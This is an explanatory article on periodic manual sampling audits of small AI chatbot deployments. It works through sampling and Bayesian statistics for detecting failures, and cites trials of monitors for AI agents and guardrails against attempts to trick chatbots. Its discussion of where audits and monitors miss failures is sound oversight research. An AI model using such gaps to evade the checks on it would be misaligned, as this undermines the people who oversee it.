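# Lightweight periodic audits of small AI deployments and what they can catch

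## What a lightweight audit is and what it looks for

In a lightweight audit, one person or a few people manually review a small sample of a live AI system's logged interactions, typically tens of them, on a regular schedule. It suits small deployments, meaning services with hundreds to some tens of thousands of interactions a month and no dedicated monitoring team. A charity or local council with a chatbot on its website may have no engineers, but it can usually spare someone to read transcripts for an afternoon every month or quarter. How useful the audit is depends on which failures the service has and on what the organisation expects the reader to find.

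### A benefits-advice chatbot

Suppose a charity runs a chatbot, built from ordinary parts, that answers questions about British welfare benefits and handles 2,000 conversations a month. The charity rents a large language model from a commercial developer, which has trained the model to refuse certain requests. The charity cannot inspect or retrain the model, but it controls the instructions, a page of text that the software places in front of every conversation. These tell the model to answer only from the official guidance that a search step supplies, mention any conditions attached to a benefit, and never promise that a claim will succeed. A content filter, which is a separate, smaller model, screens each user message before the main model receives it and each reply before the user sees it. Under a hand-over rule, when a user mentions suicide, self-harm or immediate danger, the chatbot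 must stop giving benefits advice, show the number of a crisis line and transfer the conversation to the adviser on duty.

A safety system is anything meant to prevent or limit harm from the service, including the trained refusals, the instructions, the filter and the hand-over rule. A triggering input is a user message that a given safety system should act on. For example, a mention of suicide is a triggering input for the hand-over rule, and an attempt to coax the model into writing abuse is one for the filter, though most messages contain neither.

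The software logs the text of every message and reply, the time, the filter's decision and whether the hand-over rule fired. The log stops when the conversation is transferred. At the start of each month one reviewer, an experienced benefits adviser, reads 50 randomly chosen conversations from the previous month. These make up 2.5% of the traffic and, at five minutes each, take a little over four hours to read.

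Real services look much like this. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, combines a commercial model with a search over official guidance, a step that sorts questions by what the user wants, and guardrails both before and after the model generates an answer (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). Its trial inside the government's app was also of similar size, with 641 people asking 2,670 questions in four weeks (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). At that point, the assistant could not hand users over to human staff. In the United States, Nava, a company that builds public services, piloted a chatbot that retrieves programme rules for caseworkers and explains them in plain language.

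### How it differs from other checks

Before release, testers choose the inputs, so unlike someone reading live logs, they can write a hundred messages that mention suicide and see what happens to each. However, the results describe the testers' messages and may not carry over to what users send. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company adds structured tests to its measurements of live traffic because conversations about suicide or psychosis are so rare. It also says that the error rates from these tests do not represent average traffic, because the company picks hard cases for them.

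*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring broadly as any measurement of a system after it goes live, which includes a lightweight audit. Continuous automated monitoring is a narrower category, in which software checks interactions as they happen and flags some for a person to look at. It can cover all the traffic at any hour, but it flags only what its rules or classifiers can recognise. A human reader covers very little of the traffic but can notice problems that the software misses. The Government Digital Service uses both methods, alongside automated evaluation against reference answers. Its expert reading of conversation logs is the closest to a lightweight audit, though on a larger scale than the charity could manage. For the web trial, staff scored 419 conversations by hand.

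A formal third-party audit is closer to the work of an accounting firm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They want the companies that build the most capable models to be audited by independent parties with deep access to non-public information. The charity's reviewer is not independent and cannot see inside the model. Brundage and colleagues exclude firms that only deploy other people's models from their proposal, and add that an audit of such a firm would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

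The monthly reading resembles financial auditing in one way, which is that every item has a chance of being selected. The international standard on audit sampling, which ACCA's *Audit sampling* quotes for accountancy students, requires this so that the auditor has a basis for conclusions about the whole. A random draw from the month's log meets the requirement, whereas reading only the conversations that drew complaints would leave the rest with no chance of selection.

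### Five jobs for one sample

An audit needs a more specific purpose than "read fifty conversations". An organisation may want it to estimate a failure rate, discover an unknown kind of failure, confirm that a safety system still works, detect a change, or reconstruct a known incident. Each purpose requires a different kind of sample.

A failure rate is the share of conversations in which a defined failure occurs. To estimate it, the reviewer needs a written definition of the failure that gives a yes or no for every conversation, and a random sample of conversations. "The reply was poor" is too vague, so the reviewer might instead write "the reply left out a condition that could change whether the user qualifies". *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, allows the agency's examiners to estimate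 the rate of errors in a set of loans only from a random sample. Samples that examiners pick by judgement can reveal particular errors but not how common they are.

Picking cases by judgement is useful for finding problems. In one of the OCC's worked examples, examiners look at 100 commercial loans, some of which may have the wrong accounting status. They take all four loans in the two riskiest categories and ten from each of the other two, and find five errors among the 24, including all four of the riskiest loans. They can report those errors and look for the cause, but they can't conclude that a fifth of the 100 loans are wrong, because they deliberately looked where errors were most likely. Similarly, if the charity's reviewer replaced some of the random conversations with long or angry ones, they would probably find stranger failures, but they could no longer use that month's count to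 estimate the overall failure rate.

Government auditors use the word "discovery" in a more limited sense. The Defense Contract Audit Agency audits American military contractors, and its *Attribute Sampling Policy* (2010) gives the example of a "discovery sample" of 45 corrected time records out of 2,798. The auditors already know which error they are looking for, a correction with no explanation, and they want 90% confidence that it affects no more than 5% of the records. They find it in 10 of the 45. A reviewer looking for a kind of failure that nobody has yet described has no such definition to count against, and so can't report a rate when they find nothing.

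The time-record example also shows why it is harder to confirm that a safety system works. All 45 corrections should have carried an explanation, so each one tested the contractor's procedure. But only a conversation that contains a triggering input tests the hand-over rule. If none of the 50 users mentioned suicide or danger, a reviewer can read every conversation carefully and learn nothing about whether the rule works. The charity's managers may well take the clean result as evidence that it does.

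Noticing a change requires comparing one month with another. The developer may replace the model, the charity may edit the chatbot's instructions, or users may start asking about a new benefit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks for reasons like these. The comparison works only if the definition of failure and the reviewer's strictness stay the same, because a stricter new reviewer would raise the failure count just as a worse chatbot would.

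Sometimes a person outside the audit finds a failure first. Suppose a woman complains that the chatbot told her she could not claim, and the charity wants to know what it told her and whether it told others the same. The reviewer looks up her conversation by its date, then searches the rest of the log for the same wording. The monthly sample had a one in forty chance of including her conversation, so this search depends on whether the log is complete and how long the charity keeps it. The OCC asks its examiners to check whether errors that at first look isolated have a common cause. That is sound advice here too, because a single wrong answer may come from an outdated guidance page that the chatbot's search step keeps supplying.

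### Which failures reading can find

Whether an audit catches a failure depends mostly on how often the failure occurs. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat's answers are 90% accurate, up from 76% at its earliest benchmark, and that inaccurate answers often address only part of the question. If the charity's chatbot leaves the savings limit out of one conversation in ten, a sample of 50 will contain about five examples, and a competent reader should notice the problem before reaching the last one. A hand-over rule that fails once a month affects one conversation in 2,000, so a sample of 50 would probably miss it.

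Failures also differ in how they spread over time. A badly worded instruction spoils the same kind of answer every day until someone rewrites it, while other faults come in bursts. Suppose the search step still supplies last year's benefit rates for two days in April. About 130 users have conversations in those two days, or 6–7% of the month's total, so a random sample of 50 from the whole month would contain about three of them on average. A reviewer who took the 50 most recent conversations to save effort would see none. The fault may have ended by the time anyone reads the log, while its consequences remain.

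Some failures do not show in any single transcript. For example, the chatbot might give fluent writers a full answer but more often tell people with weak English to phone the benefits office. Each reply would be defensible on its own. To see the harmful pattern, the reviewer would have to sort the conversations by the user's English and compare the groups, one of which may include only six or seven conversations in a sample of 50. Within a single conversation, signs of risk can also be spread across messages or appear in the middle of an otherwise ordinary exchange, as OpenAI observes of its own users, so a reviewer who skims to the last reply can miss a crisis that the full transcript would have revealed.

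A reviewer may also need facts that are not in the conversation to recognise an error. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports a test by the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, in which one model's answer wrongly limited Guardian's Allowance to guardians of a child who had died. The benefit is for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. If the charity's chatbot made a more plausible version of that mistake, only a reader who knew the rule or looked it up would catch it. Errors are harder to catch when an answer is right for some people and wrong for others. Tax Adviser, a magazine for tax professionals, describes a GOV.UK Chat answer that based entitlement on pension income instead of total taxable income, though it pointed to the right guidance further down. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) concluded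 from its own tests that even confident answers need checking against the guidance, particularly where personal circumstances affect the outcome. The charity's reviewer often cannot check fully, because the user never mentioned those circumstances.

Finally, a failure may not appear in the log. Suppose a user writes that she does not want to live, the hand-over rule is triggered, and the software records a transfer, but nobody is on duty because the rota has a gap. The transfer looks successful in the transcript, and the reviewer would have to compare it with the advisers' own records to learn that the user was left in an unstaffed queue.

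### What a small service changes

When a deployment is small, an auditor can read a larger share of its conversations. Fifty conversations are 2.5% of the charity's 2,000 a month, but would be 0.0025% of the traffic of a service with two million. In a deployment with 300 conversations a month, fifty are a sixth of the total, and one person could read all 300 in 25 hours, at five minutes each.

A small service, however, produces few triggering inputs. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The charity's chatbot receives about 5,000 messages a month, at two or three user messages per conversation, so at ChatGPT's rate two or three of those messages would contain such signs. The true number could be much higher or lower, since people who cannot pay their rent may be in more distress than the average ChatGPT user, but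 may also be less inclined to confide in a benefits website. If one conversation in a thousand contains such signs, the chatbot would receive two a month on average. Assuming these arrive independently, the chance of a month with none is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 13.5%, which is roughly one month in seven. For the service with 300 conversations a month, the chance is 74%. The service with two million would receive about 2,000 such conversations every month.

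Other triggering inputs are more common. GOV.UK Chat's two trials drew 508 attempts to trick it into inappropriate or harmful answers, about one for every fifty questions, and the Government Digital Service reports that its guardrails stopped them all. At that rate the charity's filter would face around a hundred attempts a month, and a sample of 50 conversations would usually include a few. The same afternoon of reading can therefore give some evidence about the filter even when it gives none about the hand-over rule. In a month when nobody mentions suicide or danger, even reading all 2,000 conversations would not show whether the rule still works. To find out, the charity would have to run a seeded test, which means sending a message that mentions suicide or danger through the live service.

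## What sampling theory says a small random sample can show

Before anyone reads the log, the charity can calculate how likely its random sample is to contain a given failure. The calculation requires only the failure rate and the number of conversations in the sample. The simplest formula assumes that the log is much larger than the sample and that the reviewer recognises every failure. Either assumption can be dropped by using a slightly longer formula.

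### The chance of catching a failure

If the failure rate is p, a random conversation is free of the failure with probability 1 − p, and all n conversations in a random sample are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The detection probability, the chance that one audit finds at least one instance, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a sample of 50 and a failure rate of 2%, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

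| Failure rate | Failures among 2,000 conversations | Average number in a sample of 50 | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 5 | 99% |
| 5% | 100 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 2% | 40 | 1 | 64% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.05 | 5% |

At a 2% failure rate, a sample of 50 conversations contains one failure on average, but more than a third of such samples contain none, because others contain two or three. Reading 100 conversations instead of 50 would raise the chance of detecting a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations from 39% to 63%. For a failure that occurs in 10%, the extra four hours would add almost nothing, because a sample of 50 is already almost certain to include one.

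The same formula can be rearranged to give the sample size needed for a chosen detection probability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses it to plan oral examinations that would test whether AI researchers understand the AI-written work they have approved. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random examinations give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, the examiners need 14 for a 50% chance, 45 for 90% and 90 for 99%. At such low rates, the paper proposes that examiners use signs of risk as well as random selection. Bland calculates in *Detecting a single event* that about 229 observations give a 90% chance of seeing an event that happens once in a hundred cases. The charity's reviewer would need 19 hours to read that many conversations.

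### What a clean sample rules out

If the reviewer reads all 50 conversations and finds no failure, the true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be 1% or 3%, since a service with either of those rates will often produce a clean sample. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence, here 95%. It is the rate p at which a clean sample would have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%.

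A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n, which is 6% for a sample of 50. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, derives the rule for officials who check election results by recounting some precincts by hand. It restates the rule as advice to test enough items that you would expect to find three bad ones if the problem were as common as you fear. The rule does not depend on the size of the population. The paper compares this to taking a handful of well-mixed sand, which will probably contain a black grain if black grains are common enough, whether it comes from a bucket or a beach.

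For the charity, 5.8% of a month's traffic is about 116 conversations. A service that gave 100 people a wrong answer last month would still pass about one audit in thirteen. So a clean audit of 50 shows that failures probably affect no more than about one conversation in seventeen, not that they are rare. The reviewer would need about 300 clean conversations to bring the bound down to 1%, and could get them by pooling several months' audits, provided the service had not changed in between.

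The 95% means that if the failure rate were 5.8%, only one audit in twenty would come out clean, and if it were higher, even fewer would. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 5.8%. Published bounds differ in how they allocate the remaining 5%. Bland's table gives 7.1% for 50 clean cases because he computes a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% for the upper end. Both figures are correct, but a charity that switched from one to the other between reports would seem to have found a change in its chatbot.

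Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule of three to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read about operations with no complications. They recommend it for samples of more than 30. For ten clean cases, the rule gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

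The same misreading occurs in tests of AI. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers deliberately degraded an AI system and then audited it in several ways. Audits with a fixed plan were poor at finding the weak spots and often passed the system. Each pass accurately reported that audit's result, but the paper warns that people could take it as evidence that the system was robust.

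An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the rate itself. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, imagine a hospital that changes how it treats sepsis and then sees no preventable deaths in 50 patients, against a national rate of 1%. The rule of three gives a risk of up to 6%, so the new treatment could be far worse than the old one. Their own formula, 2/(5n), gives a best estimate of 0.8%, which they take as a sign that the risk has fallen. That conclusion is too strong, because even if the risk were still 1%, about 60% of such groups of 50 would have no preventable deaths. The formula would also give 0.8% for any 50 clean cases, whatever the subject. Still, Quigley and colleagues are right that managers need a central estimate as well as a worst case, particularly when they compare services.

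### What changes after the first failure

If the reviewer finds one failure in 50, the best estimate of the failure rate rises from zero to 2%, and the upper bound from 5.8% to 9.1%. The bound is now the rate p at which a sample of 50 would contain at most one failure 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49 = 0.05. With two failures the bound is 12.1%, and with three it is 14.8%.

The Clopper-Pearson bound works for any number of failures. It is the highest failure rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still have at least a 5% chance. The bound falls below the true rate only when the sample contains so few failures that the chance of a count that low was under 5%, which by definition happens in at most 5% of samples. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes a short proof and applies the bound to language models that grade other models' answers.

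The first failure also raises the lower end of the range, because a failure rate of zero is no longer possible. Using a somewhat different method, *First time seeing a rare event* puts the 95% interval after a first occurrence in N observations at roughly 0.1/N to 4.7/N. For the charity that is 0.2% to 9.4%, or between four and almost 190 affected conversations a month. The failed conversation is probably more useful to the charity than this estimate, since staff can look for its cause and search the log for others like it.

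Larger samples narrow the range slowly. In *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters checked 360 responses from language models for safety failures and found 13, a rate of 3.6% with an exact interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. For one model, Claude, they found three failures in 90 responses, with an interval of 0.7% to 9.4%. The study also compared two ways of instructing the models. The first produced six failures in 72 cases and the second produced one in 72. That difference could easily be chance, since a gap at least as large would appear about 12% of the time if the two methods were equally safe. A charity that found one failure in March and three in April would have much weaker evidence that its chatbot had got worse.

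### Small logs, and when to read everything

The formulas so far treat each draw as independent, which means the same conversation could be picked twice. In practice, the reviewer reads 50 different conversations. The difference is negligible in a log of 2,000 but matters in a log of 200. Suppose two of the 200 conversations contain the failure. The reviewer misses both only if they are among the 150 unread conversations, which has a probability of 150/200 × 149/199, or 56%. The reviewer therefore finds at least one 44% of the time, compared with 39% under the simpler formula.

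Aslam and colleagues give a formula for how many of N conversations a reviewer should read to have a probability c of finding at least one of the b failures among them: (N − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/b)), rounded up. They prove that this number is never too small, and in their tests on collections of up to 10,000 items it was never more than one too large.

| Failures in the log | To read out of 200, for a 95% chance of finding one | To read out of 2,000 |
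|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 155 | 1,553 |
| 5 | 90 | 901 |
| 10 | 51 | 517 |
| 20 | 27 | 277 |

The share of the log that the reviewer must read depends almost entirely on how many failures the log contains, and hardly at all on the log's size. With two failures, the share is a little over three-quarters in both columns.

Reading the whole log is better than sampling when even one or two failures would matter and the log is short enough. With 200 conversations, the charity would have to read 155 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of two failures, which takes about 13 hours at five minutes each. Reading the other 45 takes less than four more hours and gives a full count of last month's failures. If the charity only needs to know about problems that affect ten or more of the 200, 51 conversations are enough, and reading the other 149 would take another twelve hours for little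 gain. With 2,000 conversations, the same chance of finding one of two failures would take about 129 hours of reading, and the whole log would take 167. Neither is realistic for one adviser, so the charity would do better to send seeded tests or choose conversations by some method other than chance.

Reading every conversation from last month shows what happened that month, but the charity usually also wants to know how the chatbot will behave next month. For that purpose, last month's conversations are a sample of what the service does. If a reviewer read all 300 conversations of a very small service and found no failures, the upper bound on the underlying failure rate would still be about 3/300, or 1%.

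### Reviewers who miss failures

Vets face the same problem when they test herds for disease with imperfect tests. In *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012), the chance of detecting a disease depends on the sensitivity of the test and how common the disease is. The equivalent for an audit is reviewer sensitivity, s, the share of failures in the material read that the reviewer recognises. A random conversation leads to a finding only if it contains a failure and the reviewer recognises it, which happens with probability s × p. The detection probability therefore becomes 1 − (1 − sp)^n.

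A reviewer who recognises half of all failures has a 72% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 5% of conversations when reviewing 50 of them, compared with 92% for a reviewer who recognises every failure. For a failure that occurs in 2% of conversations, the chance drops from 64% to 39%, the same as a perfect reviewer would have if the failure were half as common. The upper bound on the failure rate after a clean audit doubles, from 5.8% to 11.6%. Experiments have to measure s, the share of failures a reviewer recognises, because reviewers cannot count the failures they miss.

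Imperfect reading also weakens the case for going through the whole log, because even a complete check can miss every failure. Sergeant gives the chance that a complete check finds at least one failure as 1 − (1 − s)^d, where s is the chance that the reviewer recognises a failure and d is the number of failures present. If two of 200 conversations contain a failure and the reviewer recognises half of what they see, reading all 200 finds at least one 75% of the time. Reading 50 does so only 23% of the time, by his approximation for small populations, 1 − (1 − s × n/N)^d, where n is the number read and N is the total. Cameron and Baldock (1998) argued in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* that the usual assumptions were almost never valid, and devised an exact formula that allows for both imperfect tests and limited populations. A charity can avoid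 doing the arithmetic by hand by using AusVet's online calculator, *Sample size for demonstration of freedom (detection of disease)*, which takes the population size, the test's sensitivity, the rate to detect and the desired chance of detection, and returns the number to test.

These formulas assume that the test never raises a false alarm. An audit can nearly meet that assumption if a second adviser uses the official guidance to check each conversation the reviewer flags. But APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables* explains that, in American livestock testing, a procedure strict enough to rule out nearly all false alarms also misses more true cases. Similarly, if the second adviser dismisses every doubtful flag, some real failures will be dismissed too, so the s in the formula should be the sensitivity of the two advisers together.

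A single value of s can also hide a kind of failure that the reviewer never notices. Suppose the reviewer always notices when the chatbot is rude but never notices when it misstates the rules for Guardian's Allowance, because the reviewer has the rules wrong too. If the two failures are equally common, the reviewer's overall sensitivity is 50%. The reviewer could read the entire log and never find the mistake about Guardian's Allowance, even though the formula implies that reading more conversations will eventually reveal either failure. To use the formula safely, the charity has to estimate s separately for each kind of failure it cares about.

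### Why 250 turns are not 250 observations

Applying the rule of three to individual replies instead of whole conversations gives an upper bound that is too low, because replies in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. If the search step supplies an outdated page at the start, for example, the chatbot may repeat the same error in every later reply. In a clean sample of 50 conversations with five replies each, the rule would put the upper bound at 1.2% of replies, as if the 250 replies were independent.

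The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give as much information as a set of related ones. For m conversations of k turns each, it is mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between turns in the same conversation. If ρ is 0, turns in the same conversation are no more alike than turns from different ones, and if ρ is 1, either all the turns in a conversation fail or none do. With a correlation of 0.5, the charity's 250 turns are equivalent to 250 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 83, independent turns, and the upper bound rises to around 3.6%. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to only 50.

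The formula comes from the variance of an average. When observations are positively correlated, their errors cancel less, so the average of 250 related turns varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent ones. Using that smaller number in the rule of three is therefore an approximation, and it depends on a correlation that the charity would have to guess or estimate from past audits. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to judge each conversation as a whole and count 50 conversations instead of 250 turns.

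Whole conversations can also be correlated if the reviewer samples them in groups, such as by day. For example, a reviewer might save time by picking five days at random and reading ten conversations from each. If conversations on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, because some faults last a day or two, the 50 conversations give only about as much information as 18 independent ones, and a clean result leaves an upper bound of around 15%. Drawing 50 conversations individually from the whole month avoids this loss and takes no more reading time.

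### When the safety system has nothing to do

Suppose that 0.2% of the charity's conversations mention self-harm, which is four a month, and that the hand-over rule fails in all of them. A random sample of 50 conversations would include at least one of these failures with probability 1 − 0.998^50, or about 10%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the month's four, the reviewer would need to read 1,054 conversations, which would take 88 hours.

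The hand-over rule has its own failure rate, measured over triggering inputs, and a sample that contains none leaves the upper bound on that rate at 100%. If the sample contains one mention of self-harm and the hand-over works, the exact bound falls only to 1 − 0.05, or 95%. Three successful hand-overs would still be compatible with a rule that fails 63% of the time. Twenty would lower the bound to about 14%, but at four mentions a month the charity would need five months to receive that many, and its reviewer would see very few of them.

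*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports the same problem in a trial of a monitor designed to catch a live AI agent's plausible-looking failures before users did. The team running the trial had registered its measures in advance, including precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The monitor raised no alarms in twelve days, so precision was zero divided by zero and, under its registered rules, the team could not report any figure. No relevant silent failure reached users either, so the trial could not show whether the monitor would have caught one. The team could conclude only that the monitor had been safe to switch on, with no false alarms and no extra model costs. The charity could likewise record the number of triggering inputs next to the number of failures in every audit, so that the report to trustees does not present "no failures in no attempts" as "no failures".

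### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet

A bound on one defined failure does not cover failures that the reviewer has not thought of. Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next conversation will contain a new kind of failure in the same way that they estimate the chance that the next animal caught will belong to a new species. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of conversations reviewed. If the charity's reviewer found three kinds of failure in 50 conversations and saw each of them once, the chance would be about 3/50, or 6%. If the reviewer found no failures, the 5.8% bound applies to all the failures they could have recognised, taken together.

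In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a rule for when to stop testing. Their upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure remains valid however often the tester checks it, whereas an ordinary bound does not if the tester keeps sampling until the number looks good enough. They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which an AI judge and a clustering step had found 538 kinds of failure. At the start, about 15% of sessions would have shown a new kind of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify, with 95% confidence, that this share had fallen below 10%.

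A benefits chatbot probably has fewer ways to go wrong than a coding agent, so the charity might need fewer conversations, but the gap between 50 and 3,045 is very large. Li and colleagues also point out that their bound covers how often new failures occur, not how much damage they do. If a failure too rare for any feasible sample to reveal could cause unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can put a ceiling on the expected harm.

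### What prior knowledge adds

The charity usually has some evidence about the chatbot's failure rate before the audit, such as tests run before release or the performance of a similar service. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with the sample. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that gives each possible failure rate a probability before anyone reads the log, and then raises or lowers each probability according to how well that rate predicts the sample. Unlike a confidence bound, the resulting distribution, called the posterior, lets the analyst say that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below some figure, given the prior and the sample.

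For failure rates, analysts usually choose a beta prior. A Beta(a, b) prior works as if the analyst had already seen a + b conversations, of which a failed. After n new conversations with r failures, the posterior is Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 50 clean conversations it becomes Beta(1, 51), which has a mean of 1.9% and puts 95% of the probability below 5.7%, almost the same limit as the rule of three gives.

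The uniform prior is one of several that statisticians call "noninformative", and when the sample contains no failures, these priors can give widely different limits from the same data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that the 95% limit falls from the rule-of-three value almost to zero as a and b shrink together from 1 towards 0. For the charity's 50 clean conversations, the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), gives a limit of about 3.8%, compared with 5.7% for the uniform prior. The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), gives no usable limit, because the posterior is not a proper distribution.

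Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, argues for Beta(1/3, 1/3) as a default prior because it leaves about half of the probability on either side of the observed rate. With one failure in 40, it puts 51% of the probability above the observed rate of 2.5%, compared with 73% for the uniform prior and 37% for Haldane's. This argument doesn't apply to a sample with no failures, because the observed rate is then zero and no prior can put half of the probability below it. For 50 clean conversations Kerman's prior gives a limit of about 2.9%, so a charity that switched to it from the uniform prior could report half the risk without any better evidence. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, sees no need to abandon the uniform prior when some counts are zero. For a safety audit, the uniform prior has the practical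 advantage of giving the most cautious of these limits.

Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on what the analyst already knows. They object that a uniform prior gives a one in two chance that the failure rate is above 50%, which nobody believes of most services. Their main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that makes body structures visible on scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has reacted. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start with a prior that has the old risk, 0.15%, as its mean and gives a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without a reaction, their 95% upper limit is 0.11% and the mean is 0.022%.

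Most of that improvement comes from the prior. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, 167 patients would produce no reactions 78% of the time, so seeing none is weak evidence that the new agent is safer. The mean still falls sevenfold because the chosen prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), puts most of its probability very close to zero. The prior's mean comes from a small chance of much higher rates, which 167 patients without a reaction make unlikely. By the paper's own measure, the prior is equivalent to only 28 patients, but its shape gives it more influence than that number suggests.

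The charity can check how much its prior contributes to the result. Suppose the chatbot failed in two of 100 realistic test conversations before release, and the charity uses Beta(2, 98). After 50 clean live conversations, the 95% limit is 3.1%, which improves on the 5.8% from the sample alone as long as the test conversations resembled live ones. Suppose instead that the charity relies on a supplier's assurance that only one conversation in a thousand goes wrong, and uses Beta(1, 999). The limit is 0.30% before the audit and 0.29% after it, so four hours of reading have changed almost nothing. This prior already assumes the low failure rate that the audit was meant to test, so even if the reviewer found three failures in the 50, a rate of 6%, the posterior mean would be only 0.38%.

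Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious bound can mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To estimate the chance that she was ill, her father needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule-of-three bound overstated that rate and so understated her chance of illness, putting it at just under 2%. Using all the available information, including expert opinion, Smith and his colleagues put it at 5.3%. They conclude that analysts should be "candid" instead of "conservative" and report the whole distribution. If the charity wants to plan staff time for correcting wrong answers, for example, the uniform prior's mean of 1.9%, or about 38 conversations a month, is a more sensible starting point than the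 upper bound of 116.

Under the beta priors above, the charity can never conclude that a failure never happens, because each prior gives zero probability to a rate of exactly zero. Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with a lump of probability on a failure rate of exactly zero. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) analyses a version that puts a quarter of the probability on "never fails", a quarter on "always fails" and spreads the rest evenly. After n clean cases in a very large population, the probability that nothing ever fails is (n + 1)/(n + 3), which is 96% for a sample of 50. With lumps of 1% instead of 25%, the same 50 conversations would give 34%, and with no lumps they would give zero. The paper says the result fits the intuition of experimental scientists but calls the construction ad hoc. The idea still has defenders, and *On the Certainty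 of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) proposes another way to add such a lump.

Whether it makes sense to put a lump of prior probability on a zero error rate depends on what the charity is checking. If ordinary software inserts the crisis line's number from a fixed template, the number could plausibly be right every time. But a language model composes its answers afresh in each conversation, so perfection is not a serious possibility. A prior that gave it a 25% chance would leave the charity nearly certain that the chatbot makes no mistakes after a single afternoon of reading answers without finding an error.

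## What reliability theory says about the time between checks

If a monthly audit misses a fault, the next one can still catch it, provided the fault is still there. Engineers who maintain safety equipment and vets who monitor herds have both worked out how long a problem tends to go undetected under repeated checks. The charity can use their formulas to estimate how long it will take to find a fault and how many people will be affected in the meantime.

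### How long a lasting fault goes unnoticed

Let T be the time between audits and q the probability that each audit detects an existing fault. A fault that begins at a random moment exists for T/2 on average before the next audit. Detecting it takes 1/q audits on average, and each audit after the first adds T to the delay. The mean delay is therefore T/2 + T(1/q − 1), or T(1/q − 1/2). The University of São Paulo teaches the same formula in course slides on industrial control charts.

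For the charity, T is one month. Each check has a 39% chance of catching a failure that affects 1% of conversations, so such a failure lasts about two months on average before the reviewer finds it. A failure that affects 0.1% of conversations lasts about 20 months on average.

| Failure rate | Mean delay, 50 read monthly | Failures before discovery, 50 read monthly | Mean delay, 150 read quarterly |
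|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 months | 101 | 1.5 months |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 58 | 1.5 months |
| 2% | 1.1 months | 43 | 1.7 months |
| 1% | 2.0 months | 41 | 2.4 months |
| 0.1% | 20 months | 40 | 20 months |

Individual delays vary widely around these averages. Half of all 0.1% failures would be found within 14 audits, but one in twenty would still be undetected after 60 audits, or five years. The formula slightly underestimates the delay, because a fault that starts on the 20th affects only the last third of that month's log, and the first audit is less likely to find it. Correcting for this adds at most half a month to the mean delay. If the reviewer recognises only half of the failures they read, the mean delay for a 1% failure doubles to four months.

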